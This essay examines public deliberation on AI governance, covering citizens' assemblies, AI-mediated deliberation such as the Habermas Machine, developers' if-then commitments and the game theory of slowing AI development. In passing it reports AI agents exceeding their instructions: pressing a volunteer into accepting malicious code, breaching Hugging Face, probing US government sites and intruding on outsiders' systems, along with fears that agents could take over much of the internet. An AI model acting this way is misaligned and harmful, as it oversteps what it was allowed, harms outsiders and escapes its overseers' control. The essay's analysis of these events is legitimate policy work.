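A 2003 US law called for regular public input into nanotechnology research. One result was a research centre at Arizona State University, directed by the political scientist David Guston. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies while people still can. It includes licences, liability, technical standards and choices made in the laboratory as well as legislation, because Guston wants options other than banning a technology or letting it happen.

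Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. A fire drill is useful even though nobody knows when or where a fire will start, and in the same way people can prepare for several plausible futures without deciding which is most likely. His centre combined three activities:

- Foresight, in which researchers wrote short scenes of possible futures and scientists checked them for technical mistakes.
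- Engagement, in which members of the public discussed those futures.
- Integration, in which social scientists worked inside laboratories and brought public concerns to the people doing the research.

Guston argues that the three have to run together, because the public needs possible futures to discuss and scientists need to hear what the public values. Some evidence suggests that this can change research. After one scenario workshop on a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, the scientists developing it changed the focus of their work. No regulator had to act, which is an advantage when a technology is moving fast.

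The centre's largest exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in spring 2008, on the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. It adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of citizens questions experts and writes a joint report, by running panels in six parts of the United States that also met online. Guston judged that the forum showed a representative group of lay people can reach discerning conclusions about an emerging technology. He was assessing his own centre's project, and he concedes that others raised reasonable concerns about the online sessions and the demands on participants' time. Most of the enhancements discussed have not reached the market, so nobody has been able to test the panels' conclusions against events.

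The forum had no official recipient. Guston writes that the centre's job was to demonstrate such methods, and he asks who would run a forum to influence policy directly. He thinks institutions would need incentives to do so, and he compares this to the commercial use of university research, which spread after Congress let universities profit from their patents in 1980.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

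Experts on European AI policy appear to doubt that governments will turn to citizens. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed such experts in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*, using a policy Delphi. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and see summaries of one another's answers. The aim is usually consensus, but a policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and NGOs.

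The experts rated the likelihood and desirability of various developments, including new citizen panels on AI in the EU. They considered greater citizen participation desirable but improbable. They also broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful depends more on enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical detail. Only one in seven of those invited responded, so the sample may overrepresent people who favor public participation. That would inflate the desirability ratings, but it would also make the pessimism about its prospects more credible, because enthusiasts had no reason to understate the chances of greater participation.

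Few governments have held such an assembly. The list *Citizens' assemblies worldwide* includes only three national ones with AI in their titles, in Australia (on health), Belgium and Germany. The best documented recent case is regional. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025. The organisers, EPFL (a technical university in Lausanne) and the University of Geneva, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, so the organisers weighted the final draw to correct for this.

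The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The levy comes closest to a conditional judgment. Most of the others would need new institutions or money, and none specifies what officials may do if a dangerous capability appears.

The organisers describe the proposals as a working basis for future debate. One of their next steps was to explore how authorities might use them, so evidently no authority had agreed to do so beforehand. Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day. Less than a week before the assembly began, the Swiss federal administration had held its own workshop on future AI rules, with about 60 experts from politics, business, science and civil society. If the assembly had come first, the experts could at least have discussed what the citizens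 wanted. Co-director Marcel Salathé says in the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* that he hopes to extend the process to the whole country.

An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It was still asking for one six months later, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If METR's recent doubling time held, the time horizon of the best models would have roughly tripled between the two requests. In France, nearly 34,000 people joined an online consultation, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques* (2025), which had the ministry for AI as a partner. Participants submitted proposals and voted on them. The votes show which proposals were popular,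 but not what people would conclude after hearing the other side.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

A proposal from August 2026 divides what an assembly could do about AI into four tasks: setting values, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing emergency responses and reviewing officials' conduct. It argues that assemblies are suited to setting values and reviewing conduct, but that specialists should diagnose incidents. It also argues that an assembly is too slow to direct an emergency response but can set limits on emergency action in advance.

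The argument about values is sound, but values can be too general to guide a decision. The Swiss participants agreed that everything possible must be done to ensure that AI serves human beings. Hardly anyone would object to that principle, and it would not help an official decide whether to switch off a model that hospitals rely on. An assembly is more useful when organisers make it choose between two things that its members want.

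Leaving diagnosis to specialists is also right, though they are not always quick. AISI and Anthropic still disagreed about some of their findings three months after the July 2026 incident. Officials may have to act before such a dispute is resolved. An assembly could tell them in advance what to assume in the meantime, because the choice depends on whether people would rather risk restricting a safe model or leaving a dangerous one running.

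The proposal is most persuasive for emergencies, and medicine has a precedent. Before Covid-19, researchers in Maryland held forums where residents and health workers discussed who should get a ventilator if a pandemic caused a shortage. *Too Many Patients* (Daugherty Biddison et al., 2019) drew on those discussions in its framework for allocating ventilators across the state. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator has no time to consult the public, but can follow priorities the public has already discussed. American officials had nothing comparable in June 2026, when they made Anthropic suspend its newest models. An assembly could have said beforehand how long such an order may last and when officials must publish their reasons.

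Reviewing conduct is harder than the proposal implies. People who know how an emergency ended tend to think the outcome was foreseeable, so a review panel should first see only what officials knew when they acted. Some of that evidence will be confidential, as it was in METR's study of Anthropic, and the panel may need a judge or security-cleared members to examine it. A review may also have no effect. President Macron promised to pass on, unchanged, all but three of the 149 proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. When the convention's members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of about 3 out of 10. The grade embarrassed the government but did not oblige it to act.

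### Developers' if-then commitments

AI developers already make conditional plans. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments under which, if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until users could no longer easily get that help. Such commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, because someone who thinks it is decades away can accept a safeguard that imposes no burden until then.

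Anticipatory deliberation has the same advantage as an if-then commitment, but the public writes the conditions. Under an if-then commitment, the company decides which ability counts as dangerous, how to test for it and which safeguards to require, and it can later revise all of these. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There may be good commercial reasons for that clause, but nobody asked the outsiders who bear the risk, and they might have chosen differently.

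In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) argues that outside evaluators do not solve this problem if developers engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. Public consultations run by developers do not help much either. In DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz welcomes such experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but points out that the companies set the agenda and do not have to follow the public's answers.

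The two approaches could be combined by dividing the work as suggested earlier for computing thresholds. A citizen panel would set the condition and its consequences. Developers' specialists would propose how to test for the condition, and a public body would have to approve their proposal. A company could no longer change the consequences when they became inconvenient.

### Objections to deciding early

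Deliberating early is difficult because nobody yet knows what the technology will do, which is the information side of the Collingridge dilemma. Conditional questions reduce this difficulty because participants need not judge how likely a scenario is. But they still have to understand its consequences, and the social effects of AI have surprised even people who foresaw the technology well. A panel can therefore judge a break-in, where the harm is familiar, more reliably than the effects of AI companions on children who have not yet grown up with them.

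People may also change their minds when a hypothetical case becomes real. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, about a dozen states already had laws that would ban most abortions in that event. Some of these bans took effect within days, so conditional laws can take effect very quickly. But legislators had passed the bans when they had no immediate effect, and in 2023 Idaho and Tennessee amended theirs to clarify what doctors could do in certain medical cases.

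Governments could guard against this by recalling the original panel for a few days when the event occurs, to confirm or amend its judgment. It is less clear which view should prevail if the panel changes its mind. A change based on new facts deserves respect, but one driven by a week of alarming news may be what the earlier deliberation was meant to prevent. Officials cannot always tell the two apart, so the panel should have to explain what has changed.

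The actual event may match none of the scenarios. Probably no panel in 2024 would have considered an AI system that created fake accounts to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. But a panel could have considered any agent that harms outsiders during a test, and decided who must tell the victims and how soon. Scenarios are more likely to remain useful if organisers vary general features, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether anyone can switch the model off, instead of trying to predict the exact event. Research that Wilsdon and Willis cite supports this approach, finding that policymakers tend to ask what the risks are, while the public also asks who will take responsibility for surprises. People can decide who will be responsible without knowing what the surprise will be.

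The most serious objection in practice is that officials may ignore the result. They could easily ignore the 1994 conference and the American forum because neither had a route into policy, and GM Nation? had little influence even though the government had commissioned it. Ireland's assembly on abortion, which parliament had set up, did lead to a referendum. A legislature that wanted advance judgments on AI could likewise convene the assembly itself and set a date for its own response. It could also write the judgments it accepted into law, so that officials who departed from them would have to answer to a court. A later government could still repeal that law, but it would have to do so in public, whereas it could simply ignore a report.

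### Gaining time before an emergency

Anticipatory deliberation is a strong protection against irrelevance if officials act on it. In the earlier illustration, cutting deliberation from 12 months to five weeks removes about nine tenths of the expected loss from a restriction that is certain to end. A panel that had already spent a year on the question would achieve the same reduction if it needed only five weeks to apply its conclusions to the real event. This benefit is lost if the event happens before the panel has met, so governments should start with the scenarios that look closest and hardest to reverse, such as the publication of the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks.

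Early deliberation is less certain to prevent paralysis. People may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know how it will affect them. A software company that has not yet built its product on a particular model has little reason to oppose a rule about switching such models off. But some disagreements do not depend on commercial interests. For example, people who regard publishing weights as free speech will probably hold that view in every scenario. A panel that cannot agree should say so, and leave the legislature to choose a default while no release is pending.

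## Making deliberation faster

If an event matches none of the scenarios the public has discussed, people can start deliberating only after it happens. They then have to be quick, unless someone slows the technology down. Much of the recent work on faster deliberation concerns AI tools that moderate discussions or summarise what people think. These tools greatly speed up some stages of the process but barely affect the speed of others.

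### The six stages

An authority first gives organisers a mandate. The organisers recruit participants and brief them, the participants discuss the question, and somebody combines their views into a report. The authority then responds.

| Stage | What could shorten it | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A standing assembly with a legal right to take up urgent questions | A legislature has to create the assembly beforehand |
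| Recruitment | A pool of randomly selected people who have already agreed to serve | Members who serve for long become less like the public |
| Briefing | Materials written in advance, and AI that translates or explains them | Both sides of the dispute need to check the materials |
| Discussion | Meetings on consecutive days, or parallel online groups with an AI facilitator | People cannot listen or think any faster |
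| Synthesis | AI that sorts and summarises contributions | Participants need time to check the summary |
| Official response | A deadline with an automatic default | Officials have to examine laws and budgets and win votes |

The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, drawn by lot, choose subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and track what the regional parliament does with the assemblies' recommendations, so organisers do not have to win a new mandate for every subject. A standing assembly on AI could also have members on call who already understand technical basics such as model weights. But after a year of briefings, they would know much more than the people they represent, and lobbyists would have had time to get to know them. The assembly would therefore need to replace its members regularly.

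Holding meetings on consecutive working days would shorten the discussion itself more than any other change, and it doesn't require AI. An average citizens' assembly meets for 19 days spread over 47 weeks. If its members were given paid leave, like jurors, and met every working day, they would finish in four weeks. But they would lose the time for reflection between meetings that Involve recommends, and some people could not leave a business or a sick relative for a month.

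Parallel online groups let thousands of people deliberate in the same weekend, but it still takes each of them a weekend. Similarly, *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. AI therefore does more to increase the number of participants than to reduce the time each of them needs.

### Why the official response takes as long as before

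*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into four stages (collecting views, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis) and matches AI tools to each. These stages exclude the official response, which can take longer than all four. In Ireland's abortion process, halving the 13 months after the members' vote would have saved six and a half months, whereas holding all their discussions in one week would have saved less than five.

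Companies can also be slow to publish the results of public deliberation. Meta consults members of the public through events it calls Community Forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) came out in April 2024, about six months after the forum it covers, which met for one weekend in October 2023. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab took just as long to report on the next forum, which met in October 2024. Meta may have seen the survey results before they were published.

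In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that the remaining constraints are political and bureaucratic. Weinberg notes that institutions' responses are often opaque or absent, and suggests using AI to track what an authority does with each recommendation. This would show when an authority had not responded, but would not necessarily make it respond sooner.

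Part of the delay is legitimate, because politicians also answer to voters who were not on the panel. But officials could draft a legal text for each main option while the panel is still meeting. A deadline with an automatic default would then limit how long the choice between those texts could take.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with AI mediation is already two years old. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system at Google DeepMind to help people find common ground, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

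1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system uses the predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading statements.
5. The members vote and criticise the winner, and the system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms.

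The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. AI mediation also reduced disagreement within groups, while discussion without a mediator did not. The findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative UK sample.

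The AI mediator's lead of 56 to 44 over human mediators was modest, and so was the time it saved. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it produced a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, in a process that lasted about 15 minutes per question. The groups had at most five members. The saving would be much larger with a thousand participants, because no human mediator could combine that many opinions in an afternoon. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them among 100 virtual tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. They have not tested this yet, and they warn that a system seeking approval from a large group may produce bland statements.

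The participants never talked to one another directly, which may make people franker but gives them little chance to build trust. Agreement on a text is also a weaker result than the shared understanding Renn asks for, because two people may endorse the same sentence about facial recognition without either learning why the other was worried about it.

### Later evidence on reasons, opinions and minorities

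More recent research has examined whether AI improves discussions between people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss a policy by text. The topic was public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or live facial recognition. Before the discussion, the researchers randomly assigned participants to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned them about their reasoning without taking a side, answer similar questions in writing, or watch an unrelated video. The final sample was 1,173 Americans in 391 groups.

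The chatbot improved the discussions somewhat. An AI judge scored messages for the quality of their reasons, respect for others and efforts to find agreement. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The benefit was mostly in groups whose members disagreed. Written reflection did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. Opinions changed by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale in all three conditions, but for people who had used the chatbot, more of the change happened before the discussion began.

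This is encouraging for faster deliberation, because people can prepare separately, at any hour, and question their own views before they meet. But Li and colleagues compared seven minutes of preparation with none, not with the weeks that assembly members have between meetings. Their study, like the Habermas Machine, comes largely from Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in such tools. AI can also help during a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot had this effect even when participants knew it was an AI.

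AI has more trouble representing minority opinions in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked contributors whether they held a minority view. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

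The Habermas Machine represented minorities better: its first statements gave them weight in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them more. However, its groups were small, and their members could object to a draft. Weinberg recommends that organisers of large consultations likewise return AI summaries to participants for correction before officials see them. Organisers in a hurry will be tempted to skip this step because AI cannot do it for them.

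### Consultations run by AI companies

Over one weekend in October 2023, Meta's forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how chatbots should behave. The forum was a deliberative poll, which surveyed participants before and after they discussed 38 proposals by video. Software ran the small groups, managing the queue to speak, encouraging quiet members and intervening when someone was uncivil. Meta says its forums use groups of eight to ten people, so human facilitators would have had to run more than 150 groups.

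Compared with another 1,108 people who only completed the surveys, participants changed their ratings by a statistically significant amount on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. With 38 proposals, chance alone would produce about two such results per country, so the evidence that Americans changed their minds is weak. The largest change was about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, among Brazilians, who became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without informing the user. Chang and colleagues point out that an unchanged opinion can also be a considered one, since people kept it after hearing the arguments against it.

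Meta held its 2024 forum with 887 people in five countries. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum of 503 people in India and the United States that it organised with Microsoft, Oracle and others. Participants were wary of using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but less wary if users had to give final approval. As an example of a forum's influence, Meta cites a speech-detection tool it added to its virtual worlds after an earlier forum on harassment there.

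In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and location, vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Researchers then turned the most popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found that the resulting model was less biased across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and performed equally well.

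The experiment suggests that the response stage can be short when the organisation asking the question can also act on the answer. But it was closer to a vote than a deliberation, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. The participants also had less control than the word "constitution" implies. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers grouped and rewrote the rules by hand, and Huang and colleagues report that four people did this.

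### Landemore's three tiers

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has also called for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI, wants to use such methods worldwide. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she writes that in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible would be best if there were a few years to do it. Because there may not be, she proposes three tiers that work at different speeds.

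| Tier | What happens | When it produces a result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI models ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it must never do, then draft a statement | Within months | Something to use if time is short, with regional differences on record |
| 2 | People discuss the questions with one another online, with AI facilitators | Later, because it is harder to organise | Reasons that people have tested on each other |
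| 3 | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly | Over several years | A wider range of people, and official standing |

The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. The plan is a hedge because each tier leaves something usable if the next never happens. If there turns out to be more time, the slower tiers take over before people start treating the first draft as settled.

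The first tier could be quick. Landemore writes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week. For the second tier, Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, points to Engaged California, the state's platform for public deliberation. The platform collected answers from 7 May to 2 July before small-group discussions began, according to its *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* says that the state invited people to the discussions by lottery from among volunteers and planned a final report for the autumn. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports more than 2,700 participants. Even one state with an existing platform needed several months, and a global version would take longer.

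The plan does less to speed up the response to the document. Landemore compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. If there are only a year or two to influence AI, that is too slow, however quickly people write the document. Developers could act sooner by training models on the first draft, but they would have to choose to. Landemore points out that a small team at Anthropic wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself.

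The first draft might also be hard to replace. Companies that had trained models on it and governments that had cited it would have reasons to defend it, as Collingridge would have predicted. Giving the draft an expiry date would help, because anyone who relied on it would then need the later tiers to go ahead.

### Who answers and who asks

A consultation run through chatbots reaches only people who use chatbots, which probably leaves out most of the population in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a research review, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-run consultation about AI would therefore tend to lose the people most likely to want restrictions. Consulting more users would not correct this, but organisers could check for it by having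 human interviewers ask a random sample of the public the same questions.

Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. That is a good reason to accept a flawed first draft, but only if it is later corrected.

The models that summarise the answers have biases. Landemore cites an investigation in which *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Even an unbiased system needs a rule for weighing people's preferences. While developing a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, researchers tried one rule that counted everyone equally and another that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Both are defensible, and they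 can select different statements from the same opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews criticism of such built-in choices, including the objection that seeking maximum agreement mistakes the purpose of deliberation. Organisers should at least publish the rule, and preferably let participants choose it.

Chwalisz's objection that companies set the agenda is more serious for a fast process, because participants have little time to challenge the question. At Meta's 2025 forum, participants discussed how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who doubted that companies should release such agents at all would have struggled to change the subject in a weekend. After the 2023 forum, more participants in every country thought AI had a positive impact. They may have learned more about AI, but Meta sells AI products and benefits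 from that change. As safeguards, an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and Stanford published the results. Landemore's safeguard is to have the United Nations convene the final assembly, but that assembly comes in the slow part of her plan.

### Temporary panels and lasting publics

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that researchers on AI and democracy pay too much attention to temporary panels. In their view, people form political opinions as members of lasting groups, such as parties, churches and social movements. Members of these groups accept compromises partly because they expect to bargain with the same opponents again, whereas members of a panel that disbands after a weekend don't expect to.

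One of their examples is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for a decade over how an algorithm should rank patients before reaching a compromise most of them could accept. Tessler and colleagues, who put the process at 20 years, use the same case to argue for faster deliberation. Both have a point. Some patients probably fared worse under the old rules while the argument went on, but the parties might not have accepted a compromise from people they had only just met.

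Lasting groups can also act quickly. Organisers from ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota, meet for four hours every other Monday. After the Supreme Court's abortion ruling in 2022, some member groups were furious and others approved. Their leaders negotiated and stayed together, and the following year the coalition helped to pass major social legislation. This supports the case for a standing assembly, whose members could build similar relationships before an emergency. But members would need to serve long enough to build those relationships, which conflicts with replacing them before lobbyists get to know them.

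Farrell and Han's argument works less well when people do not yet know they will be affected. Kidney patients can organise because they know they need a kidney, but the people whose hospital an AI agent will break into next year cannot. A randomly selected panel may be the only way for people like them to be heard in time.

### Which questions survive compression

People can answer a question quickly if they already understand the stakes and the options are clear. One such question is whether a chatbot may use past conversations without telling the user. After one weekend in 2023, participants in all four countries had moved further against allowing this than the comparison groups, though in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. A short process would also suit a choice between two emergency rules that specialists had already drafted, particularly if an earlier assembly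 had decided what the rules should protect.

Speeding up deliberation does the most harm when the question is how to frame a problem. Some people see AI companions as a product-safety issue, while others see them as a change in how children grow up. Organisers of a fast online consultation have to word the survey before anyone has spoken, so they choose a frame for the participants. Members of a slower assembly can spend the first weekend arguing about the frame and then ask for different experts.

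Compressing deliberation is also risky when the losing side has to live with the result. If a citizen panel decided after one weekend to let a developer publish a model's weights, a hospital that had opposed publication could fairly say that nobody had time to test the developer's claims. It might then take the dispute to court or the legislature. The panel would have decided in time to matter, but the parties could still end up in the paralysis that deliberation was supposed to prevent.

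The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how much error is tolerable. When the restriction was certain to end, cutting deliberation from 12 months to three saved about 3.1. Suppose a wrong final decision causes a loss of 50, again an invented number. The saving disappears if haste makes a wrong decision 6 percentage points more likely. If the decision applies for only a few months and a mistake causes a loss of 10, the saving disappears only when haste adds about 30 points. A fast process is therefore much safer for choosing an interim rule than a permanent one.

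## Slowing AI development to gain time

Slowing AI development would give the public more time to deliberate, whereas compressing deliberation leaves participants less time to think. If the time horizon of the best models doubled half as often, it would grow less than threefold during an average citizens' assembly instead of eightfold. Halving the pace would therefore limit that growth as much as halving the assembly's length. Companies and governments set the pace of AI through what they fund, train and permit, but the argument that deliberation will come too late assumes that the public must adjust to it.

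### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Other research and the use of products already on the market could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

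The companies did not pause. The heads of the leading laboratories had not signed the letter, as TIME noted when three of them signed a different statement about AI risk two months later. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what followed, including hearings in Congress, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. Legislators were already working on that law, so the letter deserves only part of the credit.

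Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This is a good objection to pausing for safety research, but a weaker one to pausing for public deliberation. Citizens could have discussed in 2023 who should pay when an AI system harms an outsider, and their answer would probably still be useful. But the letter calling for a pause did not ask for such a discussion, and organisers starting from nothing could hardly have completed one in six months.

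### Calls to slow down in 2026

Calls for a slowdown returned in 2026 with support from inside AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. In late July, after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for the means to slow down later, not for a change of pace now. Their statement is nevertheless often described as a call for a slowdown.

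Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined the call the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also joined.

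Amodei's plan to pace AI development without halting it has three steps: outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI made the same pledge. In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but proposed a law limiting how fast companies may use AI to improve AI.

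OpenAI had already stopped some of its training. The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach and lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the two weeks to secure and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued.

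The second pause came in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

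These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work at short notice without a law or an agreement with its rivals. But they were brief, and OpenAI alone decided what they covered and when they ended. In August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) listed Anthropic with OpenAI and Meta among the companies whose agents had intruded on outsiders' systems.

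### Two games with different remedies

The employees' statement explains that many people who want a slowdown keep working at full speed because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists have two simple models of this situation, which lead to different remedies.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for company A, then for company B. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

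| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although they would each get 4 if both slowed. Trust doesn't help, because a company that knows its rival will slow down still gains by racing.

The second table is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The only change from the first table is that the payoff to a company that races alone falls from 5 to 3.

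| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to slow down if B slows down, and to race if B races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q to A on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. A should therefore slow down if q is above two thirds. Both companies would prefer that they both slow down, and they need only enough confidence in each other to do so.

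If the companies play a prisoner's dilemma only once, someone has to change the payoffs to get them to slow down. A government could do this by fining any company that races. In the first table, a fine worth more than 2 makes slowing the better choice whatever the other company does. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which companies slow if they trust each other. Weak enforcement may therefore be enough when combined with good information, which is also more useful when there is some enforcement.

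A stag hunt gets harder to coordinate as more companies join. Suppose there are five, and a single company that races ruins the slowdown for the rest. If each company is 90 percent sure that each of the other four will slow down, and the chances are independent, it is only about 66 percent sure that all four will. This is just short of the two-thirds confidence a company needs before it will slow down, so all five race.

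### Whether the AI race is a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang argue that two connected races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, look more like stag hunts than prisoner's dilemmas. They think each side would gain more from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. The parties could therefore slow down without a world authority forcing them to, as long as they have verification that the others are keeping their word and a witness they all believe.

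The two tables differ only in how much a company or country would gain by racing alone, so the claim depends on the size of that gain. The gain is small if reckless development would probably end in a disaster that also harms the racer, or if rivals would soon catch up. It is large if the danger is small and the first to build a very powerful system keeps its advantage. The statements of 12 September do not show which game matches the real situation, because in both games every company wants its rivals to slow down and has reason to say so.

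A government that considers the dangers exaggerated may prefer that everyone race rather than slow down, especially if it is ahead. Condon reports that President Trump believes fears about AI are overblown and has said the country will not be "putting on brakes". Verification would not persuade a government that does not want an agreement, so the remedy would have to be evidence or political pressure. Which game governments are playing therefore depends partly on how people read the evidence and what they value. Because that is ambiguous, it would be a mistake to leave the question to game theorists.

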